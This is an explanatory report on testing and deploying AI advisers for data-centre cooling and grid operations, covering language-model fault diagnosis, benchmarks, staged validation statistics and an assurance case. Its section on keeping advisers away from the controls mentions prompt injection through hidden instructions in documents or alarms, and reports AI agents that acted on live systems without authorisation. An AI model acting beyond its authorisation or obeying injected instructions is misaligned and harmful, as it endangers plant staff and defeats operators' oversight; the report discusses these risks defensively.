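Different models of the same grid may give different results. Cassiadoro and colleagues explain that companies often set a grid's limits with one kind of model, which merges the equipment at a substation into a single point, and look for violations with another, which represents each breaker. The study that set the limit might therefore not show a breaker in the wrong position. According to the same paper, modelling errors can cause false alarms or, worse, hide a problem that needs action.

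### Tests of grid advisers

The paper also found that operators seldom reconfigure the grid to solve a problem, partly because their usual software doesn't analyse the options. AI could clearly help with this, but in 2021, despite extensive research, the team knew of very little AI that anyone had validated and used on a live grid.

More recent evidence is mainly about adoption. *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, from CIGRÉ, an international association of power engineers, draws on a survey conducted in late 2022 and early 2023. It had 109 participants in 26 countries, including 58 system operators. From this and other research, CIGRÉ's working group chose five mature or promising uses, including renewable forecasting, alarm management and relieving overloaded lines.

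Simulated tests can measure the performance of AI agents. In the 2020 round of Learning to Run a Power Network, a competition that the French grid operator RTE helped to organise, agents had to keep a simulated grid running while an opponent disconnected lines. The best entry scored about 60 out of 100, where doing nothing scored 0. That score reflects real skill, but the agents acted alone, so the competition did not test whether operators would catch their mistakes. The trial by Wenskovitch and colleagues was designed to study operators, but it reported on one person.

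TenneT has since used GridOptions, which recommends switching actions, in a working control room. To judge such a tool, an operator would need to know how many of its recommendations failed a full contingency check, how many the staff refused, and how many caused trouble after they passed the check and staff accepted them.

### When data centres disconnect together

Power-flow studies usually treat a data centre as steady demand, an assumption that failed in the eastern United States on 10 July 2024. According to NERC's review, a surge protector failed on a 230 kV line, and automatic equipment repeatedly tried to put the line back into service. This caused six short faults in 82 seconds, each of which made the voltage dip. About 1,500 MW of data centre demand left the grid, equivalent to 1,500 halls like the example.

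The data centres' own equipment had moved them to backup power, as its owners intended. The grid companies had not disconnected anyone. NERC found that equipment at some sites counted voltage dips, and after three within a minute it switched the site to backup power until someone reconnected it by hand. The loss of so much demand raised the grid's frequency and voltage, and operators had to bring the voltage back down. Donnellan and colleagues report in their outage analysis that near misses involving data centres could have led to major grid outages, and that the risk of such a failure appears to have grown in recent years.

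In Sydney, a voltage dip on the grid shut down a data centre's chillers. The 2024 incident shows that data centre settings can also disturb the grid. Suppose an AI adviser recommends that the example hall switch to backup after two dips instead of three. This is reasonable for one hall, because it protects the servers and uses little diesel. But if the product gives the same advice to fifty 30 MW sites, 1,500 MW of demand could leave the grid after the second dip.

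Neither a test at a single site nor a technician's review would reveal this, because the advice is good for that site. The grid company could include this in its studies, but only if it knows the setting. A data centre operator should therefore treat a change to the dip counter like a change to the grid connection, and get the grid company's agreement first.

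## Language models as advisers on faults and procedures

A language model could draft the procedure for UPS A in seconds, but its mistakes are harder to contain than an optimiser's because a fixed limit can't correct written instructions the way it can correct a setpoint.

### What changes when the adviser writes text

Much of what a technician needs during a fault is in writing. Suppose chiller 2 trips at 2 am with a low-flow alarm. The manual lists five possible causes, the alarm log shows that a pump alarm came first, and a work order from last month records that someone replaced the pump's drive. These records are in three systems, which may each use a different name for the pump. A language model can combine them in seconds and suggest checking the drive first. Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, see this as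 the main value of language models in cooling and heating plant. They expect other kinds of software to keep controlling the equipment.

The same model can invent details, such as a valve V14 that many similar plants have but this one lacks. It can also leave out a step or give a different answer when someone repeats the question. Neubauer and colleagues cite an optimisation system whose recommendations varied from run to run. An operator can turn off most of the randomness, but the model may then give the same wrong answer every time.

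Longer answers are more likely to contain an error. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, about 18% of its 20-step procedures will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99²⁰).

Comparing two drafts of a procedure helps if the errors are random. A model that omits a certain step from 5% of its drafts would omit it from both only once in 400 pairs. But if the model was never given the page that describes the step, every draft will omit it.

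### Retrieval, calculation tools and asset lists

Retrieval is the usual way to give the model the right page. Software searches the site's documents for passages related to the question and adds them to the model's input. *ELECTRA* (Warren, Mandati and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at four US electricity companies owned by Exelon. A typical company has more than 7,500 pages of standards. The software searches by keyword and by meaning, includes up to four pages on either side of each result, and tells the model to quote the exact words with a page number. Warren and colleagues estimate that engineers can verify a quoted answer in under a minute, compared with 10 to 30 minutes before.

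A page number makes an answer easy to check, but the page may be out of date. The four companies revise their standards on separate schedules, and until someone updates the search index after each revision, the system can still quote the old rule.

Language models can also get arithmetic wrong, a weakness that calculation tools address. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes eGridGPT, a design from the US national laboratory NREL for grid control rooms. If an operator asks what would happen in the seconds after a line trips, eGridGPT writes a short program that fetches the grid data and runs ordinary stability software. If the result shows a chain of outages, it writes another program to look for changes in generation or switching that would prevent it. A digital twin of the grid then tests the proposal, and the operator reviews it.

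The calculation can be correct but not apply to the actual situation, for example if the model chooses the wrong line or passes on an old load figure.

The third safeguard compares every equipment name in the text with the site's asset list. It catches the invented valve V14 but accepts any valve that exists, including one on the wrong pump.

| Safeguard | Error it reduces | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
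| Retrieval from site documents | Instructions meant for some other plant | An outdated page, or a warning on a page the search missed |
| Calculation tools | Wrong arithmetic | A correct calculation with the wrong inputs |
| Asset-list check | Equipment that doesn't exist | The wrong valve, a missing step, an outdated list |

### The case against using language models

CISA and its partner agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. Their reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently, and that its fabrications could lead the people making decisions to create unsafe conditions, damage equipment or halt production. They also note that the models' reasoning is hard to audit, and consider it an open question whether current tools for explaining AI are good enough for OT.

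The warning is about making decisions, which leaves room for a model that only supplies information. In practice, it is easy to ask the model for a decision as well. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) connects a language model to an experimental facility, and one of its sample questions is a request to "advise if it is safe to increase reactor power". An operator who relies on the answer has let the model make the safety decision, even if a person then changes the power. It would be better to ask for the current temperatures and the limits that apply, with the page number for each limit, and have a qualified person decide whether the increase is safe.

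Fluent writing also makes errors harder to notice, which adds to automation bias. A bad paragraph can read as well as a good one, so its errors are harder to spot than a setpoint of 45°C, which looks wrong at a glance. Reviewing a procedure takes almost as much knowledge as writing it, so technicians who can review a draft safely have the least need for one.

### The case for alarm diagnosis and first drafts

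Supporters reply that people without AI also miss things, especially when too much is happening at once. Choi and colleagues estimate that grid operators could face more than 100,000 alarms a day, or more than one a second, in an emergency such as the Texas winter storm of 2021, compared with about 1,000 on an average day. Nobody can read that many, so even an imperfect summary could help, provided the operator can still see the original alarms.

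Several organisations are building such assistants:

- EPRI (2026), the electricity industry's research institute, has an application called aLLarMa that lets operators ask questions about grid alarms in ordinary language. It keeps the operational data separate from the language model and can run without an internet connection.
- Choi (2026), in *Control Room of the Future*, shows an alarm dashboard from the eGridGPT project that also runs on local computers.
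- Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes an alarm service for data centres, tested with Nvidia's Nemotron model, that diagnoses the cause of an alarm and recommends actions to technicians.

EPRI claims that aLLarMa's design eliminates hallucinations. Keeping the data separate can stop the model from altering an alarm record, but the model may still misinterpret the question or explain a correct record wrongly. Data Centre Magazine makes a more modest claim of fewer unnecessary technician visits and faster, more consistent repairs. To test this, an operator would have to count both the visits avoided and the faults found late because the assistant had advised against a visit.

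Choi is more cautious and lists several obstacles. Grid data is confidential, so little is available for training. Emergencies may differ from anything in the training data, and a model's answers are probabilistic, whereas the grid obeys physical laws.

Some diagnosis doesn't need a language model. *HardwareDx* (2026) represents each server as a graph of connected parts and trains a model on these graphs to recommend repairs. In live trials, it cut the average repair time by up to 18.3%. It covers computers, not cooling or power plant, but a buyer should ask whether a simpler model could also diagnose faults there.

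The best evidence on AI drafting comes from a task whose output software can test. Neubauer and colleagues describe four cooperating AI agents that write building energy models, run them in a simulator and correct the errors. This cut the work from four hours to nine minutes. To test maintenance procedures the same way, engineers would first have to build a simulator for them.

EPRI Journal recommends that power companies start with drafting, summarising and answering questions, where errors are easy to detect and do little harm, and have experts review any safety-critical work. Maintenance procedures only partly fit the first group, because a missing step leaves nothing on the page to notice, whereas a reader can easily detect a valve that doesn't exist.

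### What evaluations have found

The broadest test for the power industry is EPRI's. Its 94 experts cover 35 subjects, and according to Electrical India's *EPRI Publishes First Electric Sector Benchmarking Results of Public LLMs*, the set contains more than 2,100 questions and answers. EPRI's *Open Power AI Consortium Member Representative Committee Meeting* (2025) compares four models, each of which could search the web:

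| Model | Multiple choice | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88% | 63% |
| Grok 4 | 88% | 52% |

In *How Accurate Are Today's Generative AI Models* (2025), EPRI ran each test three times and gave harder questions more weight. Software scored the answers, with expert review available for difficult cases. The open-ended results are more relevant to plant work because operators responding to an alarm don't have a list of answers to choose from. On the hardest open-ended questions, the top models scored between 46% and 71%.

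Newer models have since replaced all four. EPRI adds results for new models to *The Power Sector's AI Benchmarking Hub* and still reports there that accuracy drops on expert-level tasks. The 2025 percentages therefore no longer show what the best models can do, but the gap in accuracy between the two kinds of question is still a reason to distrust multiple-choice scores.

De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *DiagnosticIQ*, tested a task closer to alarm diagnosis. They took 118 rules engineers had written for chillers, air-handling units and other equipment, and turned them into 6,690 multiple-choice questions about what a technician should do when a rule raises an alarm. The correct answers came from the rules. The best of 29 language models scored 73.6%, while nine practitioners averaged 45.0% in a smaller comparison.

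This is evidence that a model can suggest causes a technician wouldn't think of. However, the 6,690 questions come from so few rules that De Silva and colleagues treat them as roughly 130 independent cases, which raises the margin of error on 73.6% from about one percentage point to nearly eight.

The models also relied heavily on familiar patterns. When De Silva and colleagues reversed the condition in a question so that the original answer was wrong, the leading model still chose that answer 63% of the time. For example, a closed valve may explain why a running pump has no flow. If the pump is off, the lack of flow is normal, but a model that had only learned to associate "no flow" with "closed valve" would still advise checking the valve. The leading model's score also fell by 13.8 points when questions had ten possible answers instead of four.

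Good results on one type of equipment may not carry over to another. Neubauer and colleagues cite a test in which extra training raised the fault-diagnosis accuracy of GPT-3.5, a model long since superseded, from 29.5% to nearly 100% on air-handling units, but chillers needed separate training. Their review covers 66 studies up to March 2026. They judged none ready for industry to adopt, three nearly ready and 63 suitable only for research. Four had evidence from a pilot, and none reported sustained use. They still recommend trials of assistants that answer operators' questions from site documents.

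Warren and colleagues tested that kind of assistant on 932 questions with answers verified by experts. The judge was another language model, GPT-4o, which newer models have also replaced. It gave each answer marks out of five:

| Measure | Earlier version | Version with exact quotes |
|---|---|---|
| Support from the cited documents | 3.46 | 4.73 |
| Similarity to the experts' answer | 2.80 | 3.11 |
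| Clarity and flow | 4.65 | 4.31 |

The large gain in the first row is partly due to the scoring, because the judge gave credit for direct quotes and the new version was instructed to quote. In one example, both versions correctly described the locking hole on a cabinet door, but the version with the quote got five marks and the other got three. Similarity to the experts' answers improved much less, so an answer can have excellent citations and still differ from what an expert would write.

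### Convincing explanations in LC-Opt

In *LC-Opt*, Naug, Guillen and colleagues (2025) studied language models for liquid cooling, using a simulation based on the Frontier supercomputer. They trained controllers by reinforcement learning to set the coolant's temperature and flow, and to divide it among three branches in each cabinet. They then trained small Llama and Qwen models, with about 8 billion parameters each, to imitate the controllers' decisions and explain them. In the simulation, the language models, especially Qwen, kept the servers cooler and used less power than conventional rules.

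People with knowledge of the subject judged whether each explanation matched the readings and the action, covered every part of the action, and was factually correct. The paper discusses two examples with an expert's comments but gives no overall error rate for them. Both examples contain mistakes that the comments don't mention:

| | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| Branch temperatures | 42.3°C, 40.9°C, 38.1°C | 34.1°C, 33.6°C, 36.6°C |
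| Heat loads | 46.8 kW, 46.8 kW, 31.6 kW | 21.6 kW, 44.8 kW, 33.7 kW |
| Shares of coolant | 24%, 35%, 41% | 19%, 61%, 20% |
| Explanation | Temperatures are tolerable, and branch 3 gets the most coolant to meet demand | Branch 2 is cool, so the controller can send cooling to other branches |

In the first example, two branches were above 40°C, the upper limit Naug and colleagues use to score their controllers. Branch 3 had the least heat to remove. The expert found the explanation incomplete but accepted its description of the temperatures. In the second example, which the expert called one of the better ones, the controller sent most of the coolant to branch 2, the opposite of what the explanation implied.

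Larger and newer models would probably make fewer mistakes like these, but the two examples show that an expert can approve an explanation that contradicts the numbers beside it. A short program that compared each claim with the readings would have caught both mistakes.

### A procedure with a missing step

None of these evaluations scored a complete maintenance procedure. Suppose the adviser for the example hall drafts one for cleaning the strainer, a filter basket in the water pipe that supplies chiller 1:

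1. Confirm that the IT load will stay below 950 kW.
2. Start chiller 3 and wait until it is cooling steadily.
3. Stop chiller 1, then its pump, P1.
4. Lock out P1's electrical supply and test that it is dead.
5. Close valves V11 and V12, on either side of the strainer.
6. Open the strainer cover, clean the basket and refit the cover.
7. Open V11 and V12, let out any trapped air and remove the lock.
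8. Restart P1 and chiller 1, then return chiller 3 to standby.

Every step in the draft is reasonable and all the equipment exists, but the technician should also open the drain valve, V13, and confirm that the pressure gauge reads zero before opening the cover. The draft could easily omit this if the manual gives the instruction once, on page 6, for all work on water pipes, and describes the strainer on page 112. A search that returned page 112 and the four pages on either side would miss page 6.

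If V11 doesn't close fully, the cover is still under the pressure of the whole water loop. At 4 bar, the water pushes on a cover 15 cm across with a force of about 7,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 700 kg. Loosening the bolts could injure the technician.

A technician who checks only whether each step makes sense will probably approve the draft. To find the missing step, they need to ask, before opening the cover, what could still hurt them. The electrical supply is locked out, but the gauge beside the strainer reads 4 bar, so the strainer is still under pressure and they stop. They could also find the missing step by comparing the draft with the last approved procedure for the same job.

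A rule-based check finds it differently. An engineer lists the conditions that must hold before anyone opens a water pipe, and software works through the draft to see which steps meet them:

| Condition before opening the cover | Met by |
|---|---|
| P1 stopped and locked out | Steps 3 and 4 |
| V11 and V12 closed | Step 5 |
| Drain valve V13 open | No step |
| Gauge confirmed at zero | No step |

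The software rejects the draft at step 6 and lists the two missing conditions. The same rule can check every future job on a water pipe. It would also catch a draft that closed V21 instead of V12, a mistake the asset-list check would miss because V21 exists. If V21 is on chiller 2's water supply, closing it could stop one of the two chillers cooling the hall.

The check needs the procedure as structured data, and converting text into data can introduce errors. If a language model does the conversion, it might treat "isolate the strainer" as including draining it, and mark the condition as met. It is safer for the model to fill in a form, choosing each action and equipment name from fixed lists. After the check, ordinary software can print the procedure from that form, so the technician receives exactly the procedure that passed the check.

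Both checks are needed. The software can't detect a leaking valve or a blocked drain, and it will miss the omission if nobody wrote the pressure rule. The technician can see the gauge, but may be tired or in a hurry.

### Why the adviser should have no way to write to the controls

All these checks take place before someone acts, so a language model that can send commands to the plant may bypass them. An instruction such as "never change a setpoint" is a much weaker safeguard than having no connection to the controllers, because it is only more text for the model to interpret.

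A command could reach the plant in several ways. A system that writes and runs its own programs, as eGridGPT does, could run a faulty one on a computer with access to the controls. An attacker could hide instructions in a document or alarm message that the model later reads. CISA lists this attack, called prompt injection, among the risks of AI in OT. The model could also take an action that nobody requested. In 2026, AI developers disclosed that agents they were testing had acted on live systems without authorisation.

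CISA recommends that data flow only outward from the control system. The adviser and its calculation tools then work on a copy of the data, and a staging area can record each transfer for audit. A read-only account on the live control system offers less protection, because an administrator may give it wider permissions by mistake.

The restriction should also cover systems that affect the plant indirectly. An assistant that can silence an alarm, close a work order or change a work permit can endanger people without moving a valve. If it can edit the asset list or the rules for checking procedures, it can also disable the safeguards against its own errors. It should save its drafts in a separate folder, and a person should transfer anything staff will use.

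A technician takes about a minute to enter an approved setpoint by hand. If the plant needs faster changes, a conventional optimiser can make them within fixed limits, without a language model.

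## How much testing supports a claim that the advice is safe?

An AI adviser without access to the controls can still cause harm if staff follow bad advice. Before technicians at the example hall act on recommendations about chiller 3, the operator needs evidence that those recommendations are nearly always right and that a wrong one won't overheat the servers. Engineers collect this evidence in stages, starting with tests that can't affect the plant.

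### Six stages, and when to stop

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners covers part of the sequence. Operators start on equipment built for testing, where rough tests let them make changes quickly. They then test on realistic non-production systems, including hardware in the loop (real controllers connected to a simulated plant), before doing more tests on the live plant.

The guidance doesn't mention replaying past data or using shadow mode. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes both, and also puts a limited trial before full use. Naug and colleagues propose a similar order for liquid cooling: simulation, hardware in the loop, shadow mode, then supervised control of non-critical equipment.

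| Stage | In the CISA guidance? | Result that should stop progress |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of past data | No | The adviser recommends standby in an hour when the load was too high |
| Simulation with injected faults | Simulation, but no set of faults | One fault leads to unsafe advice that no data check blocks |
| Hardware in the loop | Yes | With the adviser switched off, no start command reaches chiller 3 after a trip |
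| Shadow mode | No | An unsafe recommendation, until engineers find and fix the cause |
| Supervised advice on one system | Yes, as further tests on live plant | The air gets warmer than the model and its margin allow, or staff miss too many seeded errors |
| Wider use | Not as a separate stage | A new hall has errors that the first one didn't |

Replay runs the adviser on old records as if they were live. A year of records gives 8,760 hourly recommendations, which engineers can compare with the hall's actual load. Replay can't show what would have happened if staff had followed advice to turn off chiller 3, because the chiller was running at the time. The test records should come from months that engineers left out of training. However, *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report by the safety consultancy Adelard for Britain's nuclear regulator, warns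 that splitting one data set into training and test records can't reveal a fault that affects both. For example, if the power meter read 20% low all year, both sets of records would contain the error, and the adviser could still get a perfect score.

In simulation, engineers can trip chillers, freeze sensors and delay data without risk. Testing twelve faults at five loads in four kinds of weather takes 240 runs, and testing all pairs of those faults takes another 1,320. Engineers usually test conventional software near its boundaries, such as just above and below 800 kW, because they can predict what it does in between. Adelard notes that AI can fail far from any boundary, so some runs should use conditions chosen at random.

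*Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* (2026) calls simulation-first testing necessary but not sufficient, because real buildings are noisy and change over time. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* says its method still needs validation across a range of large, working data centres.

Hardware-in-the-loop testing checks the parts that a pure simulation assumes will work, such as message formats, units, delays and the controller that starts chiller 3. It can show that the start command arrives in two seconds, but not that the chiller will start.

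Shadow mode adds live data, including gaps and late readings, but can't show the effect of following the advice. It also hides errors that build on each other, because the adviser's earlier advice doesn't affect the data it receives later. Engineers have to judge the recommendations against the true load, not just against what the technicians did. If the adviser and the technicians agree in 1,940 of 2,000 cases, an engineer should review the 60 disagreements and a sample of the agreements, since the adviser and the technicians may have relied on the same faulty meter.

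In the next stage, technicians follow the advice in one hall, with someone beside chiller 3 ready to start it by hand. This stage provides the first direct evidence of what happens when people act on the advice. The extra attention probably makes the technicians more careful than they will be a year later.

As the advice is used more widely, it will be applied in halls with different pumps, racks and staff. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much a record from one setting counts as evidence in another. In its self-driving vehicle example, 1,000 failure-free scenarios in the old setting replaced only about 120 in the new one. The new setting was milder, with adverse conditions in 9% of scenarios instead of 14%, so a record from an easy hall would probably count for even less in a difficult one.

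The operator can expand use gradually, for example from one night a week to every mild night. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a formal version called confidence bootstrapping, which limits exposure at first and relaxes the limits as safe operation improves the predictions.

### The rule of three

How much does a clean record prove? If each recommendation has a probability p of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance that n recommendations in a row are all right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

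$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3$$

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons who have not yet had a disaster with a new operation. The rule works when n is above about 30.

| Clean recommendations | Upper bound on error rate | Time at one an hour | Time at one a night |
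|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 12.5 days | 10 months |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 4 months | 8 years |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 3.4 years | 82 years |

Each recommendation also has to be judged right or wrong. For chiller 3, software can do most of this with a heat calculation. A person who spent five minutes on each recommendation would need 2,500 hours to judge 30,000 of them.

The 95% means that if the true error rate were above the bound, a run with this few errors would have less than a 5% chance of happening. It is not the probability that the rate is below the bound. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) contrasts this with Bayesian confidence, which is such a probability but requires the assessor to state a belief about the error rate before the test.

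With one error, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the operator needs about 470 recommendations instead of 300 to support the same 1% bound. With two errors, it needs about 630. If engineers change the model in response to an error, the count should start again, because the earlier recommendations came from a different model.

Evidence from earlier stages can reduce the number of tests. Suppose it leaves an assessor 80% sure that the error rate is at most 1 in 10,000. The most pessimistic assumption that fits this belief puts the other 20% just above the 1% limit. After n clean recommendations, the assessor's confidence that the rate is within the limit is

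$$\frac{0.8\times0.9999^n}{0.8\times0.9999^n+0.2\times0.99^n}$$

This reaches 95% after about 157 recommendations. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that the same approach could reduce the testing of self-driving vehicles to a feasible amount. But the reduction depends on the assessor's starting belief. An assessor who was only 50% sure at the start would need 296 recommendations, almost as many as the rule of three requires.

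### Why a clean winter proves so little

All of these figures assume that errors are independent, which is rarely true in a plant. Suppose the operator tests the adviser from November to March and finds no errors in 3,624 hourly recommendations. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.08% on the error rate. If the adviser is wrong whenever the outdoor temperature exceeds 32°C, which happens for 200 hours a year, its error rate over the year is 2.3%, more than 27 times the bound.

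A count of 3,624 trials is too high, even as evidence about winter. Load and weather change little from one hour to the next, so if the adviser is right at 2 am, it will probably be right at 3 am. If each day counts as one trial, the winter provides 151 trials and the bound is about 2%.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) explains why failures cluster. Conditions can stay for a while in a range that the software handles badly, the environment can become steadily more stressful, or a first failure can corrupt the software's internal state. A long run without failures could therefore mean that the software rarely fails, or that it fails in long clusters and none has started yet. Salako and Zhao found that in some cases a record with a few failures supports more confidence than one with none, presumably because isolated failures suggest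 that the software's failures don't cluster. They also found that if an assessor starts with too little confidence, a growing failure-free record can eventually reduce that confidence.

The operator should at least count each condition separately. *CUBICS* (2026), which proposes a method for estimating the failure rates of machine-learning components, uses a separate failure probability for each situation. In a clean year at the example hall, the 8,760 recommendations give an overall bound of 0.03%. If the 200 hot hours fell on 40 afternoons, the bound for hot weather would be about 7%. If no chiller tripped, the record gives no bound for trips.

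At two trips a year, waiting for 300 would take 150 years, so staff have to cause some deliberately. After ten successful trips, the failure rate could still be as high as 26%, but staff can also measure how much time was to spare in each one. If chiller 3 takes four minutes to produce useful cooling and the hall could have gone twelve without it, the margin was eight minutes.

### A compact assurance case

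Adelard considers it very unlikely that engineers can build enough confidence in an AI component by itself. The case for chiller 3 therefore has to cover the whole arrangement, including the controllers, the sensors and the technician. The test results in this version are invented:

| Part of the case | Example hall |
|---|---|
| Claim | Staff may follow advice to put chiller 3 on standby, and no server will take in air above 27°C even if a running chiller trips |
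| Operating conditions | IT load below 800 kW; supply-air setpoint no higher than 19°C; no work planned on chillers 1 and 2 or the cooling towers; chiller 3 not isolated, and started within the past week |
| Hazards | A running chiller trips; chiller 3 fails to start; the load is higher than the meter shows; the load rises after the technician accepts the advice |
| Evidence for the model | Test trips in which the hottest rack was at most 1.8°C warmer than predicted |
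| Evidence for the data | Thermometers compared in one water bath; a heat balance that agrees with the power meter before each recommendation |
| Evidence for the adviser | No unsafe advice on 300 nights in shadow mode, covering every season |
| Evidence for the reviewer | Technicians caught 40 of 50 seeded errors |
| Protection without the AI | A conventional controller starts chiller 3 after a trip, or if the load passes 800 kW; it worked in 60 tests out of 60 |
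| Remaining doubts | Chiller 3 may fail to start; one faulty meter could mislead both the adviser and the technician |
| Person who accepts the risk | The site's operations manager, by name, after a review by an engineer who did not work on the project |

Multiplying the results for the adviser and the reviewer can understate the risk if both rely on the same meter. Unsafe advice comes on at most 1% of nights and technicians miss at most about a third of errors, so multiplying suggests that staff would follow unsafe advice on at most about 0.3% of nights. With a shared meter, the figure could still be 1%.

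The other doubt is easier to express in money. Suppose chiller 3 is on standby for eight hours on 250 nights a year, or 23% of the time, and this saves $16 a night, or $4,000 a year. With two chiller trips a year, a trip will happen during standby about once every two years. Sixty clean starts are consistent with a failure rate of up to 5%, so the hall could overheat as often as about once in 44 years. If each overheating costs $100,000, the expected loss is up to $2,300 a year, more than half the saving. With 300 clean starts, the expected loss is less than $500 a year.

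The operations manager has to decide whether to accept this risk. The vendor shouldn't make that decision, because it doesn't bear the loss, and neither should the team that chose the adviser.

### Stronger evidence for more dangerous advice

Adelard describes three ways to justify using an AI system that will sometimes be wrong. The plant may tolerate any error, other safeguards may stop errors from causing harm, or the AI may remove more risk than it adds. The right argument and the evidence it needs depend on the advice.

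| | Alarm ranking | Setpoint change | Switching instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst likely result | A late response | An overheated hall, after some minutes | A death, or immediate loss of power |
| Main argument | It removes more risk than it adds | The plant tolerates any permitted setting | Other safeguards stop the error |
| Evidence before use | Replay of several hundred separate incidents, compared with staff who rank alarms themselves | Test trips at the highest permitted setpoint; tests of the limits and the fallback control | Tests of the rule check with deliberately flawed procedures; a qualified person's checks at the equipment |
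| Error that ends use | Staff miss more important alarms than they did without it | The air passes its limit after staff follow the advice | One instruction that could expose someone to a live part |

For alarm ranking, the operator needs a fair comparison, because people miss alarms too.

Engineers need much less evidence about the AI when it advises on setpoints. If the hall survives a chiller trip at every setpoint from 18°C to 19°C, the adviser can choose any of them without putting the servers at risk from a trip. Adelard points out that a random number generator would also pass this kind of test, so the operator still has to show that the adviser saves energy.

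Counting correct answers is almost useless for switching. At one procedure a week, it would take nearly six years to complete 300 without an error, and that would only support a claim that the error rate is below about 1%. That limit is too high where an error can kill someone. Engineers can test the rule check much faster by giving it hundreds of procedures with known flaws and confirming that it rejects every one.

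### What reopens approval

Approval applies only to the version engineers tested, in the plant where they tested it. When programmers change conventional software, they can often show which parts the change affects and retest only those. Adelard explains that this doesn't work for a trained model, because new data can remove old errors while introducing new ones in apparently unrelated cases. Even training on the same data in a different order can significantly change the resulting model.

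| Change | Why the old evidence may not apply | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New equipment, such as denser racks | The hall may warm faster after a trip | Simulation, a test trip, then shadow mode |
| Retrained model | Any recommendation may differ | Replay, simulation with faults, then shadow mode |
| Vendor update | The vendor may have changed the model or its data handling | The same as for retraining, unless the vendor can show that neither has changed |
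| Drift | Sensors or equipment no longer behave as they did in the tests | Calibration, then replay of recent months |

The operator should compare the old and new versions case by case, because an update may make the hall less safe even if it raises the number of past cases answered correctly from 297 to 299 out of 300. This could happen if the new version's one error involves spare capacity and the old version got that case right.

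CISA recommends continuously updating models with new data, which is hard to reconcile with this much retesting. A practical compromise is to collect the data continuously but retrain only once or twice a year. A model that keeps learning while in use is much harder to approve. Adelard would limit such models to uses where the plant can tolerate anything the AI might do in future.

### When to return to non-AI operation

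The operator should suspend the adviser immediately after some events, such as advice to stop a chiller when the load is too high, or a failure of the fallback control. For less serious errors, the operator needs a threshold that separates bad luck from a real decline in the adviser's performance.

Suppose the operator approved the adviser with an error rate of 0.5%. In a month of 720 hourly recommendations, it should expect 3.6 errors. Chance alone would sometimes produce more:

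| Suspend the adviser after | False suspensions if the rate is still 0.5% | Chance of detecting a rate of 1.5% in one month |
|---|---|---|
| 6 errors in a month | About one every 6 months | 96% |
| 9 errors in a month | About one every 7 years | 75% |

The lower threshold makes sense if the staff can easily do without the adviser for a week. Both figures hold only if someone finds all the errors, so the error count should come from an independent check, such as a heat balance, and not only from the technicians' refusals. CISA's example of monitoring applies a similar idea to the adviser's output, using statistical process control to flag values outside their usual range. This can give a warning before anyone knows whether the advice was wrong.

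When staff suspend the adviser, they should return the plant to a known good state, which CISA recommends that operators define in advance. In the example hall, this would be all three chillers running with a supply-air setpoint of 18°C. Staff should also decide beforehand on the conditions for resuming its use, such as a known cause and a month without errors in shadow mode. Otherwise, someone may switch the adviser back on just because the alarms have stopped.

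### When testing costs more than the adviser saves

One objection is that this testing costs more than the advice is worth. Putting chiller 3 on standby saves $4,000 a year. If the tests take 400 hours of staff time at $60 an hour, they cost $24,000, or six years of savings. If engineers also retrain the model every year and spend 80 hours retesting it, the retesting costs $4,800 a year, which is more than the advice saves.

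The problem extends beyond this example. *From Data to Valves* cites a statement in which researchers in the field list ten open questions, including the cost of modelling each building and the lack of a standard evaluation. Adelard expects that keeping an AI system's justification up to date may take significantly more effort than for a non-AI system, and may be feasible only where the plant and the software rarely change.

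The best reply is to limit what the adviser is used for. The ordinary 800 kW rule for chiller 3 needs no retraining, and conventional rules can also adjust setpoints. The setpoint rule that Naug and colleagues used for comparison warms the coolant by 0.1°C every few minutes until the servers get too warm, then cools it by 0.3°C for each request for more cooling. An AI adviser has to save more than such a rule, not just a fixed setpoint. The operator could use the adviser only to rank alarms, where testing is cheaper. Or the operator could approve its advice on chiller 3 only from November to March, which avoids the summer tests but gives up the summer savings.

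A hall that depends on a spare chiller should have accurate thermometers and regular test starts, with or without AI. If these account for 250 of the 400 hours, the adviser's savings have to cover only $9,000. The annual retest would still cost more than the adviser saves in one hall. An operator with ten similar halls would save $40,000 a year and could use the same replay and simulation for all of them, but each hall would still need its own test trip.

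## What regulators and standards require

Some evidence may be a legal requirement, so the operations manager can't settle every question about evidence by weighing costs against savings. A law binds whoever it names. Guidance, such as the joint guidance of December 2025, is only advice. A technical standard describes an agreed way to do something, and is compulsory only if a law, a regulator or a contract requires it.

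### The EU AI Act and the fire alarm example

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, sets its strictest requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI that vendors intend as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Vendors may sell such a system only if they have evidence that it is safe.

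These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date for this category to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new date will not move automatically if the standards are late again.

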